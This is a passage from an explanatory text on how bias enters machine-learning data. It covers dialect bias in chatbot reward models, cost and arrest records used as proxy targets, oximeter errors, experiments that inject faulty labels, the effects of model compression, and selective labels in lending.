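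Chew and colleagues also modelled errors in the VariErr data, and the result depended on what they counted as an error. Error rates varied more between items than between annotators when labels were compared with the consensus (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). They hardly varied between items (0.05) but varied a lot between annotators (1.19) when labels were compared with each annotator's own later verdict, though the 1.19 is a rough estimate because there were only four annotators.

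Annotators who all share an error can't find it by reviewing their own labels. Someone who doesn't know a dialect can explain why a harmless sentence in it sounds offensive, endorse the explanation a month later and find that every colleague agrees. Detecting the error takes judgements from people who know the dialect.

### Ratings that train chatbots

Annotators also influence language models, the programs behind chatbots. They see a user's request, called a prompt, with two possible replies, and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then adjust the language model to produce replies that score highly. The score is a proxy for a construct such as helpfulness or safety. In a common version, the scores r of replies A and B are fitted so that

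P(an annotator prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60% of annotators prefer reply A to reply B, the reward model's score for A ends up higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A language model that always gave the highest-scoring reply would then give A to everyone, including users who share the minority's taste. In practice, developers limit how far training on these scores can change the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the annotators' choices.

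In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They used a program to translate the prompts and replies into African American Language, then checked how often each model still scored the better reply higher. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it favoured a reply that gave out a number.

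All 17 models also scored replies in mainstream English above their translations into African American Language, but this result is less secure. Speakers of the dialect had rated one translation tool's output as only moderately natural, so the models may have given the translations lower scores because the writing was awkward. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. However, reward models normally score replies to prompts, and these texts had no prompts.

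Even when the prompt was in African American Language, every model preferred a reply in mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English. The loss of accuracy is more clearly a failure, since no user benefits when a model rates a worse reply above a better one.

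*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) tested ten reward models by changing the dialect of a question while keeping the reply the same. Eight gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small and their direction varied by subject. On average, the models favoured mainstream English in questions about algorithms and African American Language in questions about logic and planning. An overall average can hide such opposing biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) also found opposing biases in leading reward models, which avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly.

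*Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed ten families of openly available language models through each stage of training. The finished models answered nearly everyone in standard English. In one model, a measure of how far replies adopted a user's British spelling fell from 0.17 to 0.06, where 1 would mean that the replies differed as much as the requests did. For African American Language, it fell from 0.02 to almost nothing. Although the replies were similar, direct preference optimization (DPO) still favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American Language or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. This held in all ten families after adjustment for length and for how likely each reply already was. However, the researchers chose that test after seeing some of the data. Their planned analysis found the same pattern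 in nine families, but it was statistically clear in only two.

Annotators' choices are unlikely to be the only cause. In two of the preference datasets, less than 1% of prompts contained recognisable dialect, so annotators rarely had to judge it. The model that Kou and colleagues examined most closely already tended to match prestigious varieties more than stigmatised ones before any preference training. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models tested were more likely to continue text in African American English with mainstream English than with the dialect, which a model could learn from web text in which the dialect is scarce.

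## What the recorded numbers stand for

Many models need no annotators because an organisation's records already contain a number that looks like the right label. A hospital has records of what each patient's care cost, and a court can look up whom the police arrested again. These numbers can be poor measures of what the organisation wants to predict, even though they seem more objective than opinions about whether a comment is offensive. If a hospital uses cost to identify its sickest patients, for example, it may underestimate illness in a group that receives less spending for the same illness. This error is called measurement bias, and it can occur even when every figure in the records is correct.

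### Checking what a number measures

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many harms people attribute to algorithms come from confusing a construct with its proxy. They recommend the checks that psychologists and political scientists apply to tests and surveys.

Recorded numbers can be systematically wrong even for height, which anyone can measure with a ruler. A ruler's small random errors cancel out when many readings are averaged. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would not remove that error, so the averages would exaggerate the height difference between men and women.

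One check is reliability, meaning that a measure gives similar results when the construct hasn't changed. Some US school districts score teachers by changes in their students' test results. One New York teacher with 26 years' experience got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching probably didn't change that much.

The other check is construct validity, or how well a number measures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

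| Aspect | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's jump from 6 to 96 does not |
| Content validity | Does the proxy cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth and education, which are also part of socioeconomic status |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be sound? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
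| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up a different construct? | A measure of socioeconomic status that matched gender perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not used to calculate it? | Measured height should partly predict weight |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? | Poorer health should go with lower socioeconomic status |
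| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Schools have fired teachers over doubtful scores |

A measure can pass some of these checks and fail others, so validity is a matter of degree and depends on how the measure is used. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that grade the output of other language models.

### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

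A simple model of measurement bias is

proxy = k × construct + noise

where k is a factor that differs between groups. Suppose the construct is need for care and the proxy is spending. Group A spends 1.0 unit per unit of need, while group B, whose members find it harder to see a doctor, spends 0.7. A hospital offers extra help to everyone whose predicted spending is at least 7 units. Even if it predicts spending perfectly, people in A qualify at a need of 7, and people in B only at a need of 10, because 7 ÷ 0.7 = 10. Someone with a need of 8 gets help in group A but not in group B, where the same need produces only 5.6 units of spending.

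As with the bank's loan records, collecting more data of the same kind or leaving out group membership would not change k. Testing the model on new patients doesn't reveal the fault if the test compares predicted spending with actual spending. Both are 30% lower in group B for a given need, so the model appears equally accurate for both groups. Only a separate measure of need would show the difference.

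### Medical cost as a measure of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for high-risk care management. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

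The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample contained 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients, all insured. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical spending for a year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. The programme automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

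At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. But Black patients' spending was about what the algorithm had predicted, so the algorithm was nearly free of racial bias in predicting cost. Among patients with the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995.

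The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients in the sample cost $8,442 on average, so equally ill White patients would have cost roughly $10,200. If k is 1 for White patients, it is therefore about 0.8 for Black patients, though real spending is not strictly proportional to the number of conditions. Black patients had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes of the spending gap, including transport, jobs that make appointments hard to keep, distrust of medicine and discrimination by doctors. They could not determine from their data how much each contributed.

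To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded during the year being predicted, data unavailable when a prediction is made, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

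A more realistic test was to train three new models on the same features, again without race, and change only the target variable.

| Target variable | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
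| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models are defensible ways to find patients who might benefit, but predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The chronic-conditions model predicted cost less accurately. That matters to a hospital trying to save money, though these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and increase some kinds of spending.

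Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced cost as the prediction target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the sample, features and training method unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The test used past data, and the companies and hospitals still had to adopt a new target.

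### What later work adds

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, asked what a hospital could do if it could only train models to predict spending. Using a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy, they trained two models to predict future cost. One used all 150 features. The other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and more Black patients. Removing past spending made the model rely on illness, which is a closer measure of who needs the programme.

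Developers may also be able to spot a bad target without a full audit. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* introduces the AEquity method and tests it on total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions. With data from 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available, AEquity could identify which of these targets produced the least bias.

*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a similar fault in a hospital algorithm that predicted how long patients would stay. Case managers were meant to focus on patients likely to leave soon and speed up their discharge. Patients from poorer zip codes tended to stay longer, so the algorithm would have directed help away from them. Its developers abandoned it before deployment. Length of stay was a poor proxy for who would benefit from a case manager, even if the records were accurate.

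These studies make the 2019 result look less like one company's mistake. They don't show how the care-management algorithms hospitals use today perform, because AEquity and the smaller cost model were both tested on existing datasets and the length-of-stay algorithm never went into use.

### Instruments that read differently

Physical instruments can also introduce bias. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much light is absorbed, but skin pigment absorbs light too. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples and found that the devices missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* uses oximeters as an example of how a device can introduce racial bias into the health records that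 developers use to train models.

Here the error is closer to a fixed amount added to the reading than a multiplier. Suppose an oximeter reads three points too high for one group and correctly for another, and a hospital gives oxygen to anyone whose reading is below 92%. If a patient from each group has a true level of 90%, the oximeter shows 93% for the first, who doesn't get oxygen, and 90% for the second, who does.

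How much this harms a model depends on how it uses the reading. If the reading is a feature and the target is an accurate outcome, such as death within a week, the model may learn that a reading of 93% is more dangerous for some patients than for others, provided it has features that distinguish them. If the reading is itself the target, the model can't learn this, because training treats the wrong number as the right answer. A hospital needs a blood test to find the error, because comparing one oximeter with another that has the same fault won't reveal it.

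### Illness that nobody recorded

Medical records contain only the illnesses that someone looked for. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 with the same disease, and doctors test 80 of the sick people in group A but only 50 in group B. If the test is perfect and the developer counts everyone without a positive result as healthy, the disease appears to be 1.6 times as common in A. A model trained on these records will underestimate the risk in B, and when it predicts that B's untested sick patients are healthy, checking it against the same records will count those predictions as correct.

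A model's features can also be misleading when they reflect how often people see doctors. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who use a lot of health care. Such a model may perform differently for people who rarely see a doctor.

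The same objection applies to counting chronic conditions, the better target in the care-management study. A condition is counted only if it has been diagnosed, and the Black patients in that study had fewer outpatient visits than the White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9). If this left more of their illnesses undiagnosed, the true gap in health was larger than the recorded one. The blood pressure readings and laboratory results in Obermeyer and colleagues' study provide some independent evidence of the gap, but they too exist only for patients who had those tests.

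### Arrests as a measure of crime

Courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial and how to sentence people. The scores are usually meant to predict whether someone will commit another crime, but crimes often go unrecorded, so developers predict arrests instead. COMPAS, for example, defines reoffending as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. That definition misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts arrests of innocent people, who may make up a substantial share of those arrested in some groups. *Race, Generation and Custodial Citizenship* (Simon, 2021) reviews research that found remarkably high odds of arrest in 1997 among Black youths who had not been involved in a crime.

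Arrests don't distort the comparison between Black and White people in one consistent direction. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police recorded in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. Every incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White.

| Offence | Arrests when the offender was White | Arrests when the offender was Black |
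|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For assault and robbery, arrests understate Black offending relative to White offending. Much of the difference comes from where the incidents happened. Police made arrests in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area, with similar rates for Black and White offenders within each place. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude unreported crimes.

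The table also suggests that a model trained on arrests would badly underestimate the risk from some kinds of offender, whatever their race, because about three quarters of recorded rapes led to no arrest.

For drug offences and drink-driving, the racial difference is reversed. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) used a national survey that asked people about their own offences and arrests. Black and Hispanic men who reported these offences were more likely to have been arrested for them than White men who reported them. Police find many of these offences through their own patrols, and the resulting records can be used to justify more patrols.

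Zilka and colleagues then estimated how this affects four risk scores in use at the time. They started with arrest records from Harris County, Texas, and estimated each group's offences from

offences = arrests ÷ arrest rate

If police make an arrest for 20% of one group's offences and 10% of another's, 100 arrests in each group imply 500 offences in the first and 1,000 in the second. The researchers distributed the estimated unrecorded offences among people in the Harris County data, giving each person a partly simulated criminal history. When they compared Black and White people of similar age and sex with similar arrest records, Black people's scores were higher by 0.5% to 2.8% of the score range. When they matched people on the partly simulated histories instead, the gap grew to between 4.5% and 11.0%, so the comparison based only on arrests had hidden most of it.

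These larger figures depend on the surveys and on how the researchers assigned unrecorded crimes to people, so they are estimates of a possible bias. The evidence also suggests that policing doesn't account for all racial differences in arrests. The Sentencing Project's *One in Five* concludes from surveys of victims and offenders that higher arrest rates among people of colour correspond to higher offending for certain violent crimes, and to a lesser extent for property crimes. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, found that few researchers had tried to measure how much bias arrest records cause in risk scores.

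### When better predictions are worse

When a model is trained to predict a faulty proxy, giving it more information can make it worse at predicting the construct, even though more information normally improves predictions. Suppose two people each have four past arrests. Police make an arrest for 40% of offences in the first person's neighbourhood and 20% in the second's, so the first person has probably committed about 10 offences and the second about 20. If past behaviour predicts future behaviour, and the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, the first person is less likely to offend again. But police are more likely to arrest that person for any given offence, so a model that includes neighbourhood as an input can assign them a higher risk of arrest.

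Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turned this into a rule. A developer should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is positively related to the proxy but negatively related to the construct, or the reverse. They proved that leaving out such a feature reduces the average squared error in predicting the construct, provided that the full model's prediction changes linearly with the feature. The same holds if the feature is unrelated to the construct. The rule is hard to apply because a developer can calculate the feature's relationship with the proxy from the records but has to estimate or assume its relationship with the construct.

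Tests based on the proxy would favour the wrong model here, because knowing the neighbourhood does improve predictions of arrest. Comparing the score with its competitors may not help either. Jacobs and Wallach warn that COMPAS would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, which could give a false sense of security. The same problem arose in care management, where the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Vendors that had never shared data or code could therefore build the same racial gap into their products and all be rated accurate.

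### When a proxy is good enough

If users want to know the recorded number itself, they don't need to justify it as a proxy for something else. A hospital planning next year's budget needs to estimate what patients will cost, so the model that misjudged Black patients' illness could be suitable for its finance department.

A number used as a proxy for something else can still work well if its errors are random. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that when the proxy equals the construct plus independent noise, adding features generally improves predictions of both. Random errors in billing, for example, would make a model less precise without consistently favouring one group. People with equal need should have about the same expected value on the proxy, whatever their group.

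Checking this requires evidence other than the proxy itself. Measuring the construct directly may be too expensive for a whole training set but affordable for a few hundred people. A hospital could give full medical examinations to a random sample from each group and compare the results with spending. The sample has to include people who rarely seek care, or it will repeat the gap in the records.

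For crime, even a small sample of this kind may be impossible to obtain. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues instead tested how much their conclusions depended on their assumptions about unrecorded offences. They simulated future crimes under a range of assumptions, using 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. Including the neighbourhood in a model made its predictions of crime worse if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data alone weren't enough to determine which assumption was true.

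## Which data faults matter most

A real dataset often has too few people from some group, unreliable labels and a poor target variable at once. A gap in a model's results doesn't show which of these faults caused it. Researchers can separate their effects by adding one fault to an existing dataset and comparing models trained with and without it.

### Adding one fault at a time

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) introduced faults into training data from five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images. In some experiments they removed part or all of a disadvantaged group. In others they kept the group but changed some of its positive labels to negative, to imitate doctors missing a disease more often in one group. None of the models received group membership as an input, and all were tested on unaltered data.

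The table gives the average true positive rate gap over ten runs, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points. "Positive" is the outcome that brings someone help or spares them a penalty, such as having a disease that needs treatment or not reoffending. The second column shows how well a separate model could predict the group from the other features, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

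| Prediction and groups compared | Group revealed | Unaltered data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest disease, by sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| High income, by marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Low-crime community, by race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| High income, by sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
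| Skin tumour, by skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Good credit, by age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| No reoffending (COMPAS data), by race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing a group entirely made little difference in most rows. A chest X-ray model trained without images of women detected 39% of women's positive cases, compared with 44% for a model trained on both sexes. This is probably because diseased lungs look much the same in men and women, so images of men provide most of the information needed to detect disease in women. Rolf and colleagues' formula allows for this, because in it a group's error also falls as the number of examples from other groups grows.

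The clearest exception is income by sex, where removing all women from the training data raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21. With a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, the gap rose from 0.10 to 0.30. One possible reason is that this dataset records some people as "husband" or "wife". A model trained only on men can learn that husbands often earn well, but it learns nothing about wives. Removing 80% of the women left the gap at 0.09, so the remaining 20% were enough to prevent most of the increase.

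Removing unmarried people from the training data narrowed the income gap. In the original data, 45% of married people had high incomes, compared with 7% of unmarried people. A model trained only on married people therefore probably predicts high incomes more often, so it identifies more unmarried high earners but also produces more false positives.

Flipping labels did far more harm. When every positive label for women in the chest X-ray data became negative, the model found only 3% of women's positive cases, while the share it found for men rose slightly to 52%. The model had learned from the women's images to treat signs of disease in a woman as evidence that she was healthy.

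### Why the model has to recognise the group

A model can apply a different rule to one group only if it can tell who belongs to it. Ceccon and colleagues call the inputs that make this possible "proxies", but they are group-revealing features, not stand-ins for a construct. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain their effect with a standard rule of probability:

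P(label | image) = Σ P(label | image, group) × P(group | image)

Suppose that in both group A and group B, 80% of people whose scans show a certain shadow have a disease, and that a model reports disease whenever its estimated probability exceeds 50%. Doctors label every case in group A correctly but miss 60% of those in group B. Among scans with the shadow, 80% from group A and 32% from group B are therefore labelled as diseased. If the scan also reveals the patient's group, the model learns both rates, so it detects the cases with the shadow in group A and misses those in group B.

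If the scan doesn't reveal the group, the model learns a single average for both groups. With equal numbers of such scans from each group, that average is 56%, and the model finds the cases in both groups. If B supplies two thirds of the scans, the average drops to 48%, and the model misses the cases in both groups. A comparison would then show no gap between the groups, even though the faulty labels had harmed both.

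After the researchers flipped all the positive labels of Black defendants in the COMPAS data, the model correctly identified only 7% of the Black defendants who didn't reoffend, down from 68%, and only 22% of the White ones, down from 85%. Yet the gap between the two groups was 0.15, slightly smaller than before. Another type of model identified none of the defendants who didn't reoffend in either group, so its gap was zero.

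Jones and colleagues tested their account on eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a group attribute. They flipped 25% of one group's positive labels and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the score for guessing the group was below 0.9. Above that level, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the group became easier to guess from the images. Models trained on the faulty labels also picked up more information about the group when the images contained more of it, but models trained on the original labels did not. This is presumably because knowing the group helps a model predict labels that are wrong for only one group.

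Removing features that reveal group membership should therefore narrow the gap, and it did when Ceccon and colleagues removed them one by one from the income data. But the labels are still wrong, so removing the features may only spread the harm across both groups.

The size of the mislabelled group matters too. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms and grouped the images by make of machine. They mislabelled 30% of patients in one of the two dense categories. When the mislabelling affected only images from Fujifilm machines, which supplied 2.7% of the total, the true positive rate for those images fell from 92.3% to 75.0%, while the rates for other makes barely changed.

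When the fault affected Hologic machines, which accounted for 89% of the images, the result depended on the labels used to set the model's cut-off. The researchers chose the cut-off to give 10% false positives on a separate validation set. The model still found 89.8% of dense Hologic images when that set had correct labels. When the set had faulty labels, many dense images that the model had flagged correctly counted as false positives. This raised the cut-off needed to meet the 10% target, and the model found only 51.8% of dense Hologic images.

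### When adding people doesn't help

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that with even mild label bias, it can be better to leave a group out than to include it. In six of the table's eight rows, removing the group gave a smaller gap than flipping 20% of its positive labels, and the gaps were equal in the other two. But only the difference for marital status is clearly larger than the variation between runs, and in that case removing the group narrowed the gap even when the labels were unaltered. The evidence supports checking a group's labels before collecting more of them, but it is too weak to justify excluding anyone. Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating their results as a reason to neglect inclusion, and suggest using scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups mainly for testing.

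The experiments have other limits. Real annotators seldom mislabel every positive case in a group, and their mistakes tend to cluster on difficult cases instead of falling at random. The test data were "unbiased" only in that the researchers hadn't altered them. The COMPAS test labels still came from arrests, and a program had extracted the chest X-ray labels from radiologists' reports. The table therefore shows how much harm an added fault does, but not the effect of any fault already in the original labels. The models were also small by current standards, and none generated text.

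Leaving people out of a dataset should matter more when the useful features differ between groups. Face matching is a likely example, because it relies on details that distinguish one person from another. Hair colour distinguishes many people in Sweden but few in Korea, so a system trained mostly on Swedes could learn to rely on a detail that doesn't help with Koreans. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* reports that models for facial analysis, a related task, do better on darker faces after training on a richer set of faces.

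### What more data can fix

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to work out whether collecting more data would narrow a particular gap. They divide each group's expected error into three parts, so that the gap between groups A and B is

gap = |(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)|

N is noise, the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded features. B is statistical bias, the error caused by the gap between the model's typical prediction and the best one. V is variance, the error caused by which examples happened to be in the training set. For yes-or-no predictions, the formula multiplies noise and variance by weights, because random variation can correct a model whose typical answer is wrong.

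Suppose a loan model has 10% error in group A, made up of 6 points of noise, 2 of bias and 2 of variance. In group B it has 20%, made up of 9, 4 and 7. The gap is 10 points, and each part calls for a different repair:

- Variance contributes 5 points. More examples of the same kind reduce it, especially examples from B.
- Bias contributes 2 points. More examples don't help if the model is too simple to fit both groups, but a more flexible model might.
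- Noise contributes 3 points. Reducing it requires new features, such as rent payments for people with no credit history.

Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, equalising their expected errors requires either recording more information or accepting worse predictions than the best possible model would make. Differences between the groups in separate sources of error can also partly cancel, so reducing one sometimes widens the overall gap.

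They applied this to the same kind of income data that Ceccon and colleagues used. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates (the share of high earners the model missed) by 40%. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives would remain even with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%. The researchers suggest that the recorded features may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case more detailed job categories could help.

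Their other cases also point to different repairs. In book reviews, the model predicted ratings less accurately for female authors, and the trend suggested that collecting more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap. In intensive care, the model predicted deaths most accurately for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the sample, so a small share of the data didn't always mean a high error. Error rates among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, which showed where to look for missing features or collect more records.

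Chen and colleagues found that more data often helps, while Ceccon and colleagues found that removing most of a group often does little harm. The two findings are compatible. The income dataset has 32,561 people, about a third of them women, so removing 80% of the women from a training set still leaves more than 1,500. At that size, the variance that extra examples would reduce may already be small.

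The decomposition measures error against the recorded labels, so it leaves out label bias. Adding more records with the same faulty labels would not correct that bias.

### Data or algorithm

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Hooker (2021) argues that model design also contributes to bias, whereas some researchers argue that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. According to Hooker, developers' choices of model size, training length and compression affect rare cases more than common ones. Repairing the data requires knowing in advance which groups are at risk and having complete labels for them, which is seldom possible with millions of images or web pages. Hooker adds that blaming the data lets model designers treat bias as someone else's responsibility.

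Her main evidence comes from compression, which lets a model run on a phone. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training set and blond men 0.85%. They then repeated the training while gradually deleting 95% of the network's weights, the numbers it learns. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the share of non-blond men wrongly classified as blond rose by half, while the same error rose by 6% for women.

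In absolute terms these changes are small. The false positive rate rose from 0.9% to about 1.4% for men and from 4.1% to about 4.4% for women. The share of blond people the model missed rose from 63% to 68% for men and from 19% to 27% for women. The gaps between men and women in both kinds of error narrowed slightly in percentage points. Compression hurt some groups disproportionately, notably older men, whose false positive rate doubled. But the largest disparity, the higher miss rate for blond men than for blond women, existed before compression.

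Later work also finds mixed effects. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) measured how far a network exaggerated links between the label "chubby" and other facial attributes. Deleting 99.5% of the weights raised the score for "big nose" from 1.9 to 8.6 but left the score for "big lips" roughly unchanged. In language models, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that storing weights less precisely increased stereotyping and unfairness but reduced toxicity. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which used 13 bias benchmarks, warns that this kind of compression can amplify or suppress bias unexpectedly.

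Training choices can also increase or reduce bias. Hooker notes that networks learn rare and difficult examples late, so stopping training early can hurt small groups. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) predicts that longer training increases amplification in models with more parameters than training examples and reduces it in models with fewer, though its mathematics describes simplified models.

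Whether privacy protection worsens bias is also disputed. Some methods protect privacy by limiting how much any one example can change the model and by adding random noise. This affects small groups more because the model usually fits them badly and would need larger changes to improve. Hooker cites evidence that such methods reduced accuracy most for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African American English. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute report that their more accurate private image models had gaps between groups no larger than those of non-private models with similar accuracy. The earlier gaps may therefore have come from poor accuracy rather than privacy protection itself.

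The best reply to Hooker is that the data usually set the direction of an error and model design changes its size. She largely accepts this, since she attributes the biases in her examples to which groups the data over- or under-represent. The income experiments also support it, because changing the labels affected the gap between men and women far more than changing the model did. Across three types of model, the gap was 0.08 to 0.10 with unaltered data and 0.55 to 0.57 with all of women's positive labels flipped. Design had more influence when unmarried people were missing from the training data, where the gap was 0.29 with logistic regression and 0.16 with a random forest.

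*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper, distinguishes where bias enters from who is responsible for it. The two are easy to confuse because developers often choose the data as well as the model. In the care-management study, for instance, the researchers replaced cost with chronic conditions as the target variable. That could be called a change to the data or to the design, but the developer chooses the target in either case.

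## Data produced by earlier decisions

A bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it lends them the money. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court or committed a crime if released. Outcomes like these are called selective labels because an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and content moderation. Even if every recorded outcome is accurate, the people with recorded outcomes may differ from those without them.

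### What the refused would have done

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans, and they all look alike in the bank's records. The loan officers know many of the families in group A and can often tell who will repay, but they don't write this knowledge down. They know nobody in group B, so they approve half of its applicants at random.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
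| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 700 (70%) | 700 (70%) |
| Approved | 500 | 500 |
| Approved and repaid | 450 (90%) | 350 (70%) |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 250 (50%) | 350 (70%) |

The two groups are equally reliable, and the officers approved them at the same rate. But the bank can see repayments only from approved applicants, and in those records group A looks 20 points better. A model that can recognise the groups will rate A as safer. Testing it on other past loans would seem to confirm this, because the same officers approved those loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants mismeasure the accuracy and fairness of credit models for all applicants.

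*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the error as a confusion between two probabilities. The bank wants P(repays | features), but its records give it

P(repays | features, approved)

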